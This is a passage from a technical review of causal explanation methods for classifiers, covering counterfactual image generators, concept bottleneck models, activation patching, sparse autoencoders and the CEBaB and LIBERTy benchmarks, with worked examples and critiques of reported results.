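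Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) return to named concepts in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*. They build the classifier into the diffusion model through a layer of concepts that users can switch on and off. On CelebA, their edits changed the classification at least as often as those of earlier methods and stayed closer to the original pictures. The edits also preserve correlations between features, but correlations don't show which feature causes which. Ageing turns hair grey, but dyeing someone's hair grey doesn't make them older. A generator needs causal information to treat these two changes differently.

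### When one concept causes another

Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, supply this knowledge as a graph and let neural networks learn the functions. They tested the idea on handwritten digits that they had altered so that thicker strokes were brighter:

t := 0.5 + ε_T

i := 191 · σ(0.5ε_I + 2t − 5) + 64

Here t is thickness, i is brightness and σ is the logistic function. A third assignment generates the picture from t, i and a noise term for the handwriting. Suppose a particular digit has t = 2 and i = 159.5, and we want to know how it would have looked with t = 3. Pearl's three steps give the answer, as they did for the shadow.

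*Abduction* means inferring the noise. Since (159.5 − 64) / 191 = 0.5, and σ equals 0.5 when its argument is 0, we have 0.5ε_I + 4 − 5 = 0, so ε_I = 2. This digit is brighter than its thickness alone would make it. The noise in the picture itself is the handwriting.

*Action* sets t to 3.

*Prediction* gives a new brightness of 191 · σ(1 + 6 − 5) + 64, or about 232, and the model draws the same handwriting with thicker, brighter strokes. A digit with t = 3 and ε_I = 0 would have a brightness of only 204.

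In the trained model, thickness and brightness come from networks that can run backwards, which makes abduction exact for them. The picture comes from a VAE, whose encoder infers a code z. The model then calculates

x̃ = x + μ(z; new t and i) − μ(z; old t and i)

where μ is the decoder's prediction. Adding only the difference to the original picture preserves details that the decoder would otherwise blur.

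Because they knew the true process, Pawlowski and colleagues could compare these pictures with correct counterfactuals. When they increased the thickness by 2, the mean pixel error was 17.6 for the model with the full graph. A model without the arrow from thickness to brightness had an error of 31.8, because it drew thicker strokes but left the brightness unchanged. A model whose pictures depended on neither had an error of 41.6. Yet the model with the missing arrow scored best on fit to the observed data, with a lower bound on the log-likelihood of −5,526, compared with −5,693 for the full model. Fit to ordinary pictures is therefore not a reliable measure of how good a model's counterfactual pictures are.

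A deep structural causal model explains a classifier if one runs the classifier on both x and x̃. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, combine a causal model of the concepts, a generator and the classifier for this purpose. They report a probability of sufficiency,

P(ŷ_do(z = z′) = ŷ′ | x, ŷ)

which is the probability that changing a concept from z to z′ would have changed the classifier's answer for picture x from ŷ to ŷ′. In one example, a classifier had labelled a woman and a man as young. Adding glasses changed neither answer, but giving the man grey hair made the classifier label him as old. An intervention on age also makes grey hair and glasses more likely in the new picture. If ageing would turn someone's hair grey with probability 0.4, and the classifier goes by hair colour alone, age has a probability of sufficiency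 of 0.4. Its causal concept effect would be 0, because that definition keeps the hair as it was.

Bjøru and colleagues relied partly on a large language model to choose the direction of the arrows in their graph. They also used the whole original picture to represent everything that the concepts leave out. This remainder therefore still contains the original hair and glasses, although their framework assumes that it is independent of the concepts.

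| Method | Causal graph of the world? | Does changing a concept also change its effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal concept effect (Goyal and colleagues) | No | No, if the generator works as intended |
| Independent factors (O'Shaughnessy and colleagues) | No | No |
| StylEx | No | Only if one coordinate controls both |
| DiME | No | Only if this helps to change the class or keeps the picture realistic |
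| Deep structural causal models (Pawlowski and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |
| Concept framework (Bjøru and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |

Recent work replaces some of the specially trained parts with general-purpose models. In *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026), a vision-language model takes an intervention and a causal graph, updates the concepts that depend on the changed one, and keeps the others. A diffusion model then edits the image to match. The paper acknowledges that the diffusion model itself cannot be made to follow the causal mechanisms, so the graph controls the image only indirectly, through the list of concepts.

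### Errors in the generator

A generator can fail by changing the image too little. *Positional Segmentor-Guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Spatially Localized Image Synthesis* (2026) describes this as a known problem with deep structural causal models. If researchers train the image generator only to fit the data, its images may not reflect the new values of the concepts. When a requested smile doesn't appear, the classifier's score stays the same, so smiling wrongly appears irrelevant to the decision.

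*High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) checks two properties that every correct counterfactual must have. Effectiveness means that setting "smile" to 1 produces a smiling face. Composition means that setting a concept to its current value leaves the picture unchanged. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) also measures realism by comparing the distributions of generated and real pictures.

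A generator can pass all of these tests and still produce the wrong counterfactual. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) proves that observational data almost never determine a unique answer to a counterfactual question about an image. Suppose that half of young people and half of old people wear glasses. In one model, half of the population wears glasses throughout life. In another, half wears them only when young and the other half only when old. Both models fit the data and correctly predict the result of an experiment that changes people's ages. But if we ask how a young person with glasses would look when old, the first model keeps the glasses and the second removes them. If the classifier uses glasses as a sign of age, the two models explain its decision differently.

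For such cases, Bjøru and colleagues suggest reporting the range of answers from all the models that fit the data. In this example, the probability that the person keeps the glasses could be anything from 0 to 1, so the data alone don't narrow it, but further assumptions can. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) cites a result showing that counterfactuals are identifiable if there are no hidden common causes and each variable always rises with its noise term. Brightness in the digit example meets the second condition, but a whole picture has no obvious order from low to high.

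Real data offer few ways to check a counterfactual image. Pawlowski and colleagues also built a model of brain scans in which greater age enlarges the fluid-filled ventricles and shrinks the brain. They suggest that, if their graph is correct, a second scan of the same person some years later could serve as an approximate counterfactual for age. There is no comparable second photograph for checking a change of sex.

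Komanduri and colleagues separate methods that discover causal factors from methods that generate counterfactuals using labelled factors. An explanation could use either. CausalVAE, for example, could in principle generate the pictures for a causal explanation, but its faults would carry over into the explanation. If changing its shadow coordinate also moves the lamp in the picture, a classifier that uses only the lamp will appear to depend on the shadow. Labels can introduce errors too. The model in *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) predicts missing labels from the picture, which saves labelling work, but when a prediction is wrong, abduction starts from the wrong label.

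### Erasing concepts

Some methods remove concepts already in an image, which avoids having to model the whole image. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) uses a multimodal language model to name the items in an image, locates each one with a segmentation model and fills its place with plausible background. It takes the resulting drop in the classifier's confidence as the concept's effect. OCCAM needs neither a fixed list of concepts nor access to the classifier's internals. It uses no causal graph of the world, so removing a lamp would leave its shadow behind. It also suits objects and parts better than properties like smiling, which can't be cut out of a face.

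On one network, ResNet50, removing the most influential concept from each picture with OCCAM lowered the confidence by 94% on average, compared with 84% for CE-FAM, an earlier method that, unlike OCCAM, needs access to the network's internals. Part of OCCAM's effect may come from removing very large regions. In a summary of how a classifier recognises macaws, "parrot" and "plumage" had large effects, while "beak" and "eye" had small ones. A large effect for "parrot" is to be expected, because removing it removes the object the classifier is supposed to recognise.

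Russo and colleagues argue that the filled-in background does not cause the drops, because the edited pictures as a group are statistically very close to the originals. However, the edited pictures keep everything outside the removed region, so this similarity is weak evidence about the region itself.

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) erase concepts from the classifier's activations, so they don't need to generate an image. Their abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the classification when they erase all the others. Their contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the classification. These are the counterparts of sufficient and necessary sets of pixels.

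To represent a concept, they use CLIP, a model that encodes pictures and text in the same space, and average its codes for several captions that mention the concept. A linear formula translates the classifier's activations into CLIP's space, and another translates them back. One of their three erasure methods changes the activation vector z to

r = z − CG⁺(Cᵀz − t)

The columns of C are the concept vectors, G is CᵀC and G⁺ is its pseudoinverse. The entries of t are the desired strengths, zero for erased concepts and unchanged for the others. For example, let "sea" be (1, 0), "boat" be (0.6, 0.8) and the picture's vector be (2, 1). Both concepts have a strength of 2. Erasing "sea" while keeping "boat" at 2 gives the vector (0, 2.5). The second entry has more than doubled, which shows how erasing overlapping concepts might produce activations unlike those of any real picture.

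A vocabulary of 300 concepts has 2³⁰⁰ subsets, so Canizales and colleagues limit the search. They also assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class, which means that testing a set takes only one run of the classifier's last layers. They report evidence for this assumption, but the equivalent assumption fails for pixels. In Kelly and Chockler's ladybug example, uncovering more of the ladybug changed the prediction to "newt".

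The search often finds hundreds or thousands of sets of concepts. The study divided pictures into groups, such as all the correctly classified deer, and for most groups, ten or fewer sets covered every picture. Sets of one or two concepts tended to apply to more pictures than larger sets did. The method uses no causal graph of the world, so it is not designed to change a concept's effects when it erases the concept.

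Some of the explanations are strange. When CLIP classified satellite images, "fairy" and "coal" were among the five most widely applicable explanations for recognising annual crops. For lakes that it mistook for forest, one explanation combined smoke, rat and duck. CLIP may be using shortcuts, but a vector calculated from captions about fairies may also represent something else, such as a colour or a texture. Faulty translation between two models cannot be the reason, since CLIP was both the classifier and the source of the concept vectors. To find out what "fairy" represents, a researcher would have to change candidate properties in the satellite images one at a time, which would again require a reliable generator.

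## Can causal concepts be built into a classifier, or found inside one?

Changing a smile in a photograph requires a reliable image generator. If a classifier has an internal variable for smiling, anyone with access to the classifier can change that variable instead. Researchers can train a classifier to have such variables or look for them in an existing network.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model, introduced by Koh and colleagues in 2020, classifies a picture in two steps. One network predicts a score between 0 and 1 for each named concept, and a second network predicts the label from those scores alone. For a bird, the scores might be 0.9 for "yellow belly" and 0.2 for "pointed beak". A user who sees that the belly is not yellow can change the first score to 0, and the second network then predicts the species again. Like CausalVAE, the model needs concept labels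 for its training pictures.

The scores can contain information beyond the concepts they are named after, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the only concept is "long shadow" and the label is the side the lamp is on. If researchers train the two networks together, the first may learn to give long shadows a score of 0.95 when the lamp is on the left and 0.85 when it is on the right. Both scores mean "yes", so the concept predictions look perfect, but the second network can use the difference to predict the side. A reader would wrongly conclude that the shadow's length decided the answer. Setting both scores to 1 removes the difference, so a correct concept score can produce a worse label.

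Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would remove this leak, but the model would lose accuracy if the named concepts omit something the label depends on. According to *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), adding variables without labels restores the accuracy but makes the model respond less to corrections. The paper instead represents each concept by a vector that combines one embedding for "present" and one for "absent". This design has since become common, although a vector can carry far more leaked information than a single score.

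### Adding a graph of the concepts

In a plain bottleneck model, every concept affects the label directly and none affects another. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts insurance premiums. If a user corrects "smoking", the predicted health conditions don't change.

The Causal Concept Graph Model learns which concepts to predict from which others. It first predicts all the concepts from the picture, then predicts each one again using the other concepts that a learned matrix allows and an embedding computed from the picture. The matrix starts from label statistics, and training removes weak arrows and applies CausalVAE's penalty on loops. During the second step of training, the model receives the true concept labels instead of its own predictions, which is meant to reduce leakage.

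The arrows in the graph describe how the model computes its answer and need not match causes in the world. Dominici and colleagues point out that a model could predict smoking from lung cancer and a heart attack from smoking, even though smoking causes lung cancer. The graph would still describe that model correctly.

On four datasets, the model's accuracy over all concepts and labels was 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points lower than an ordinary network's. On CelebA it was 78.2%, compared with 79.6% for the ordinary network. Correcting one concept can improve other concepts as well as the label, which is impossible in a plain bottleneck model. Dominici and colleagues report a gain of about 15 points on uncorrected variables after seven corrections on CelebA, and up to 25 points on concepts alone. However, the axis labels on the corresponding plots stop at 10, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

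Their published examples are also hard to reconcile. In the graph for CelebA, "attractive" is a cause of "wearing lipstick", but a counterfactual that adds lipstick also changes "attractive". In a graph without loops, changing an effect should not change its cause. The two examples may come from different training runs.

In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) argue that the graph should match causal relationships in the world. They object that concept graph models capture only associations. For instance, if a model uses both "smoker" and "cough" to predict lung cancer, a reader might think that coughing less would lower the risk.

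The method first runs a causal discovery algorithm on the concept labels, which leaves the direction of some arrows open. A large language model with access to relevant documents then chooses a direction for each of these arrows or deletes it, by majority vote over ten queries. On data simulated from known graphs, the language model reduced the number of wrong arrows from 17 to 7 for Sachs, a network of proteins with 17 true arrows. It made no difference for Hailfinder, a weather network with 66 true arrows, where 22 errors remained. Both networks are well-known published benchmarks, so the answers may have been in the language model's training data.

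Each concept is then a weighted sum of its parents, but a separate network chooses the weights anew for every picture. These are the accuracies for the final label, in per cent, where "reduced" means that the researchers removed some concepts on purpose:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Plain bottleneck | Concept embeddings | Causal bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 75.0 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 74.7 |
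| Birds | 60.3 | 56.8 | 56.2 | 58.1 |
| Chest X-rays | 80.0 | 76.6 | 80.1 | 80.5 |
| Asia (lung disease) | 71.0 | 71.2 | 71.1 | 71.4 |
| Asia, reduced | 71.0 | 56.0 | 69.7 | 70.8 |

The causal model loses little accuracy, but the last row also shows a weakness. With some concepts removed, the plain bottleneck's accuracy fell to 56.0%, while the causal model's stayed at 70.8%. De Felice and colleagues count this as an advantage and explain that the causal model passes on residual information from the input. This leak also makes the model's answers harder to explain, because information that bypasses the concepts affects them.

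It also weakens a test that both groups use. De Felice and colleagues built a hiring example in which "attractive" affects "qualified", which affects "should be hired". They fixed "qualified" and measured the causal concept effect of "attractive" on the hiring decision. The effect was zero in their model, but it rose from 12.3% to 21.9% in a plain bottleneck model, where every concept connects directly to the output. In Dominici and colleagues' model, the remaining effect was also zero on each of four datasets.

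The zeros follow from the graph, which has no other path between the two variables. But both models also use an embedding of the picture for the final prediction, and this embedding may encode how attractive the face is. Fixing the named variable doesn't change the embedding. A fair test would change the face itself, which again requires an image generator.

De Felice and colleagues' test with coloured digits shows more clearly what a graph can add. All the odd digits were green in training, and all the even digits were green in the test. At first every model, including theirs, failed to tell whether a digit was odd or even. But the language model had deleted the arrow from colour to parity in the graph, so once the researchers supplied the correct digit by hand, their model's accuracy rose to about 90%, more than for any other model.

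Corrections of this kind do not require a causal model of the world. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a model with a concept graph, in which correcting a concept can change either the label alone or also the concepts that depend on it. The paper uses causality as a guiding analogy and makes no causal assumptions.

### Training concepts to have the right effects

A graph determines which concepts can affect the output but not how much each one does. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) makes the size of each concept's effect a direct target of training. Its CCW-Net keeps most of an existing network and adds a concept layer and a new output layer. Each concept is a vector. Its length, between 0 and 1, shows whether the concept is present, and its direction shows how the concept appears. The output layer is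 built so that a vector of length 0 contributes nothing.

Let M be the concept vectors for one input, h(M) the output and h(0) the output with every concept off. Let Δⱼ be the change when concept j alone is switched on. Training penalises departures from three conditions:

- *Necessity*: switching on a concept that is absent leaves h(M) unchanged.
- *Sufficiency*: h(0) plus the Δⱼ of all the concepts that are present equals the expert's output.
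- *Independence*: h(M) − h(0) equals the sum of all the Δⱼ.

An expert might give a pitch command of 4 for an aircraft that is following another and climbing. The second condition holds if h(0) is 0, "lead pursuit" alone gives 1 and "climb" alone gives 3. Independence then requires that the two together also give 4.

"Necessity" has an unusual meaning here because the condition concerns absent concepts, whereas a set of pixels is necessary if removing it changes the classification. The condition also seems to conflict with the other two conditions. If "dive" lowers the command by 3 in a diving aircraft and contributions add up, switching "dive" on in a climbing aircraft should also lower the command by 3, but the necessity loss penalises any change. Training may therefore encourage the network to ignore a concept that somebody switches on by hand, and the main results do not test such corrections.

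Rountree and colleagues instead measured what share of the effect on the output came from concepts that were present. For aircraft control and CarRacing, a driving simulator, they swapped concept vectors between similar inputs. For birds, they set each concept to absent in turn. The earlier models are CW-Net, a similar wrapper, for the first two tasks and a plain bottleneck model for birds:

| Task | CCW-Net | CCW-Net without the causal losses | Earlier model |
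|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| CarRacing | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Bird species | not trained | 91.3% | 41.6% |

At any time, two of the four aircraft concepts and one of the three driving concepts are present, so CW-Net's shares match an even spread over all the concepts. Most of the improvement comes from the architecture. The causal losses add 6 points for the aircraft and 2 for driving, and the 2-point difference is within the margin of error.

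A high share is not always desirable, either, because this measure counts reasoning from absent features as a fault, even though such reasoning can be sound. Hesse and colleagues found that image classifiers use the absence of features as evidence. A bird classifier, for example, may have good reason to rule out a cardinal because there is no red plumage.

CCW-Net was less accurate than CW-Net, and the gap depended on the task. Its mean squared error was 0.125 against 0.122 for the aircraft, and 0.0419 against 0.0015 for driving, although both models completed the track. CCW-Net's error was the same without the causal losses, so they did not cause the gap. CCW-Net is also sensitive to wrong concept labels. In a separate set of runs, corrupting 10% of the labels reduced the share for the aircraft from 97.3% to 71.6% but hardly changed concept accuracy.

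### Replacing activations

If a network wasn't designed around concepts, researchers can test a guess about what a component represents by activation patching, which means copying the component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose the task is to look at two pairs of objects and answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. A simple algorithm computes P (whether the first pair matches) and Q (whether the second does), and answers "yes" if P = Q.

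Suppose the first input has P = 1 and Q = 0, so the answer is "no", and a second input has P = 0. If some neurons represent P, copying their activations from the run on the second input into the run on the first should change P to 0 while Q stays 0, so the answer should change to "yes". If the answer stays "no", either those neurons don't represent P or the rest of the network doesn't use P in this way.

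Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks, defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. There must be a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables such that changing the network and then translating its state gives the same result as translating first and then making the matching change in the algorithm. In practice, researchers measure interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often the network's answer after a swap matches the algorithm's prediction.

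A concept may be spread over many neurons, so the method first applies an invertible function φ, the alignment map, to a layer's activations. It replaces some of the resulting coordinates and applies φ⁻¹. In the rotation example from the section on identifiability, two neurons with activations (2.2, 0.4) hold z = (1, 2). Replacing only the first neuron's activation would change both factors. The method instead undoes the rotation, sets z₁ to 3 and rotates back. The activations become (3.4, −1.2), and z₂ stays at 2.

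This raises the question of how complicated φ may be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network counts as implementing any algorithm. Roughly, if the activations still identify the network's input, φ can compute P from them, and φ⁻¹ can then select an activation that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires. The algorithm's computation then happens in φ rather than in the network.

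They also showed this in experiments. One task was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". With a flexible enough φ, language models with random weights matched an algorithm for this task in 100% of the swaps. The smallest trained models matched it too, although they could not do the task.

The result resembles Jørgensen and colleagues' proof that a causal model passes every experiment if one may decide afterwards which actions count as interventions. The remedy is also similar, since one has to restrict the map beforehand. Sutter and colleagues note that the problem does not arise if φ must be linear, as in most earlier work. They also found that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as a language model was trained, so a match through a simple map is evidence about what the network has learned. But there is evidence that networks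 encode some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map may miss those. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between this risk and the risk of leaving the map unrestricted.

### Sparse autoencoders

Activation replacement starts from a guess about the concept, whereas sparse autoencoders look for concepts without one. They convert an activation vector into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input, and reconstruct the vector from that list. Researchers hope that each feature represents one concept, but as with ordinary autoencoders, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee this.

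*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) obtains a guarantee by training an autoencoder on differences between pairs of texts. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three concepts and share two. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the difference between the two texts' activation vectors using as few features as possible.

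The rotation example shows why this helps. A change in the first factor alone, (1, 0), becomes (0.6, −0.8) in the rotated coordinates, so describing it takes two features instead of one. The rotated coordinates could describe changes with fewer features only if the factors kept changing in one exact ratio, such as 0.6 to 0.8.

The proof excludes such coincidences by assuming that the size of each change varies continuously. It also assumes that the network encodes concepts linearly, that there are no more changing concepts than dimensions in the activation vector, and that no two concepts always change together. Under these assumptions, the features match the changes in the concepts up to order and scale. The continuity assumption suits concepts that change gradually, such as brightness, better than a switch from English to French.

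They compared these shift autoencoders with ordinary sparse autoencoders and with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on concept labels. The scores are mean correlation coefficients (MCC) for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from 2024:

| Data | Shift autoencoder | Best ordinary autoencoder | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language (single words) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
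| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

The shift autoencoder had a large advantage only on artificial data with correlated concepts. On the three sets of realistic prompts, it was only slightly better than ordinary autoencoders, and on two of them it was far behind the probes. Joshi and colleagues don't claim that their method is better in general.

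A high correlation between a feature and a concept does not show that changing the feature changes only that concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), who included two of the shift autoencoder's developers, tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They used about 380,000 artificial sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and two models, Gemma-2-2B and the even smaller Pythia-70M.

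By the usual measures, the features looked well separated. Most predicted only one concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features. For each concept value, such as "past tense", the researchers then found the feature that correlated with it most. They set that feature to five times its highest normal activation and measured the effect on all the concepts at the model's last layer.

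Selectivity here means the effect on the intended concept value divided by the sum of the effects on the values of the other concepts. When the concepts were almost uncorrelated in the training data, average selectivity on Pythia was 0.29 for a standard sparse autoencoder, 0.84 for a variant called Top-K and 0.29 for the shift autoencoder. On Gemma, the corresponding averages were 0.25, 0.45 and 0.37. Since there are seven to nine other values, a score of 0.29 means each moved, on average, roughly 40% to 50% as much as the intended one.

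The side effects arose because each feature affects several concepts, not because features interfered with one another. When the researchers changed two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the features that detect a concept in the input may differ from those that control it in the output. The strength of the intervention may also matter, because five times the normal maximum is far outside the range the network encounters in use.

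Rountree and colleagues found a similar gap in their aircraft task, where iVAE scored a perfect 1.000 for disentanglement, but the concepts that were present accounted for only 47.6% of the effect on the output. In both studies, a measure of how well features predict concepts was a poor guide to the effect of changing them.

### Interventions inside variational autoencoders

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, applied such interventions to models trained for disentanglement. They trained six types of VAE on five image datasets, three times each. They changed the input, changed the values of single latent variables, swapped activations between images, and measured how much of an effect passed through a given part of the network.

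One measure Roy and colleagues use is causal effect strength, the average squared change in the generated picture when one latent variable is set to a fixed value. Within each dataset, models with better disentanglement scores tended to have weaker effects. Roy and colleagues explain that a stronger KL term limits how much information the latent variables can carry, so some become inactive and no longer affect the picture.

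This is less of a drawback than it may seem, because the measure counts all changed pixels, not just the right ones. A variable that changes the whole background will score higher than one that controls a smile. VQ-VAE, which uses a fixed set of discrete codes, scored close to zero, which Roy and colleagues treat as a limitation of the test. None of the six models has a causal layer, so the study doesn't show whether interventions work better in a model that has one, such as CausalVAE.

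### What an outsider can check

Building concepts into a classifier requires labels and new training. De Felice and colleagues avoided the manual work for chest X-rays by having a language model propose the concepts and a vision-language model label the images. However, each concept then means whatever the labelling model responds to, which may not be what the concept's name suggests. When concepts are built in, someone who doesn't know the network's weights can, if the operator allows it, check the concept scores against labelled images, correct them and see whether the answer changes as it should.

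Searching an existing network for causal concepts does not reduce its accuracy, because the network isn't changed. The search requires access to the activations, which companies seldom give for their most capable models. An outsider with that access can repeat the search on a copy with random weights to check whether the alignment map alone could account for the result. They can also measure how a change affects every labelled concept, not just the intended one.

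Activation replacement can also test a model with built-in concepts for leaks. In the hiring example, an auditor could hold all of one applicant's named concepts fixed and replace only the embedding behind "should be hired" with another applicant's. If the decision changes, it depends on something in the photograph that the named concepts don't cover. Repeating this for many pairs of applicants who differ in attractiveness would show whether the embedding has reintroduced the bias.

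## Are causal explanations more faithful than saliency maps?

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers need a case where they already know how the model behaves. They can create one by changing one thing in an input and rerunning the model, or by planting a shortcut in the training data that the model is almost certain to learn. Methods that estimate the effect of a change have performed best in several such tests, but mostly against other concept-based methods. The tests seldom include saliency maps, and in one planted-shortcut test that did, the maps revealed the shortcut.

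### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Each rewrite was supposed to change one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or unmentioned, and leave everything else alone. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" became "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". This produced 15,089 texts in all. Five people then labelled the aspects of each text, and five gave it a star rating. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the aspect had its intended value.

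The true effect of the change on a classifier f is

f(rewritten review) − f(original review)

This is Goyal and colleagues' causal concept effect, applied to a single review. The classifier gives a probability for each of the five star ratings, so the effect is a list of five numbers. If the probability of four stars falls from 0.7 to 0.1, the effect on that rating is −0.6. An explanation method has to predict the list without seeing the rewritten review. Abraham and colleagues measure its error by the distance between the predicted and actual lists, the difference in their direction and the difference in their size.

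A correct explanation here describes how the classifier behaves, which can differ from how people rate restaurants. Changing the service from negative to positive raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but it raised the predictions of BERT, a language model from 2018, by 1.42 stars. An explanation of BERT should therefore report the 1.42-star effect.

Abraham and colleagues included a simple baseline called Approx, which replaces the rewritten review with another real review that has the aspects the rewrite would have. For the lobster example, it might choose a review that complains about bad pasta and a rude waiter but calls the room beautiful.

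*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) later tested two other approaches on the same data. The first instructs a language model to rewrite the review, changing one aspect and holding the confounding ones fixed. The second also searches for a similar real review, but learns what counts as similar. It trains an encoder to place a review close to rewrites that change the right aspect and far from rewrites that change the wrong one.

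The table averages the three error measures for BERT across both studies. Each study trained its own BERT, but Approx scored almost the same in both, so a rough comparison is reasonable.

| Method | Source of the estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on human edits | A rewritten review | 0.31 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | A rewritten review | 0.32 |
| Causal matching | A real review, chosen by the trained encoder | 0.55 |
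| Approx | A real review with the right aspects | 0.61 and 0.62 |
| S-Learner | A simple model that predicts BERT's output from all four aspects | 0.64 |
| INLP | BERT's activations with the concept erased | 0.71 |
| CONEXP | The observed difference between groups of reviews | 0.72 |
| CausaLM | A language model retrained to ignore the concept | 0.77 |
| TCAV | The gradient along a concept direction | 0.87 |
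| Random guess | None | 0.87 |
| ConceptSHAP | Shapley values for concepts | 0.97 |

Rewriting the review clearly worked best. Among the methods that Abraham and colleagues tested, only S-Learner and CausaLM control for other concepts. S-Learner did better than the observed difference and CausaLM did worse, so controlling for confounders did not guarantee a good score. The comparison was also uneven, because S-Learner and Approx use the direction in which the aspect changes, while CausaLM, TCAV and ConceptSHAP do not, and CausaLM can only estimate the effect of removing a concept.

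The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. INLP predicted the direction of the effect slightly better than Approx, and S-Learner's estimates were closer to the effect by distance. When the classifier only had to tell good reviews from bad ones, even the observed difference had a lower direction error than Approx (0.64 against 0.75).

Some of the error comes from relying on one review. Averaged over five classifiers, Approx's error was 0.58 with a single match. Using ten random reviews with the right value for the changed aspect lowered the error to 0.54, even though they were chosen without regard to the other three aspects. With ten matches each, Approx's error was 0.49 and causal matching's was 0.46, so averaging helped more than the causal refinements did.

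### Counterfactuals from a known causal model

Gat and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for counterfactual methods. They call a method order-faithful if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger average causal effect. They prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. For any method that uses only observed data, one can add a hidden common cause that makes its ranking wrong. However, the proof relies on the approximate counterfactuals giving the right prediction on average, which a language model's rewrites may not do.

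Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, tested this with structural causal models that they wrote themselves. The three tasks are to predict whether a nurse will experience violence at work, identify a disease from a forum post and rate a job applicant. In the model for nurses, one equation sets the department D from gender G, race R and noise:

D = round(0.5G + 0.4R + 0.4 + ε)

The result is limited to values from 0 to 3. For example, a man (G = 1) with R = 0 and ε = 0.9 is assigned to department round(1.8) = 2, psychiatry. If he had been a woman (G = 0) with the same noise, the department would have been round(1.3) = 1, intensive care. GPT-4o writes an interview for each set of values, using the same template, the same personal details and no random choice of words. The true effect of gender is the difference between a classifier's outputs for the two interviews, which includes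 the effect of the change in department.

These are the averages over the three tasks and five classifiers. The last column shows how often a method correctly judged which of two changes had the larger effect, where guessing gives about 0.5:

| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a fine-tuned encoder | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 |
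| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Concept erasure (disease task only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Rewriting had clearly outperformed the other methods on CEBaB's restaurant reviews, but here it ordered the effects no better than chance. Toker and colleagues explain that people and language models both make small edits, so a method scores well on CEBaB if it edits as a person would. For example, a language model asked to make the male nurse a woman may well change only the gender and leave the specialty as psychiatry.

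This difference is partly because the two benchmarks measure different effects. CEBaB measures the effect of changing one aspect while the others are held constant, while LIBERTy also lets the change affect everything that depends on that aspect. The language model does not know the equations that define these dependencies, so it has to guess what else should change.

Better causal instructions did not clearly help. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on the job-applicant task. An instruction to hold every other concept fixed, which is wrong for this benchmark, had a slightly lower error (0.54) than the most detailed prompt (0.57), which names the concepts to hold fixed and those that may change. They nevertheless describe the detailed prompt as the best. Using the prompt with the lower error throughout would probably not have changed which method won, because the best matching method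 had an error of 0.35 on the same task.

That method doesn't use the causal graph either. It trains DeBERTa, a small language model, to predict the label. Then, among the texts that have the new concept value, it picks the three with the most similar activations. Its error was lowest, at 0.16, when the classifier was itself a fine-tuned DeBERTa. For GPT-4o the error was 0.48, only a little below the 0.52 for matching on predicted concepts. In Gat and colleagues' tests on restaurant reviews, a similar method that used an encoder trained to predict the star rating did no better than choosing a review at random.

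Even the best method could mislead an auditor. Work experience, education and race were the three concepts that most influenced GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants. Instead of race, the best method listed age and rewriting listed socioeconomic status.

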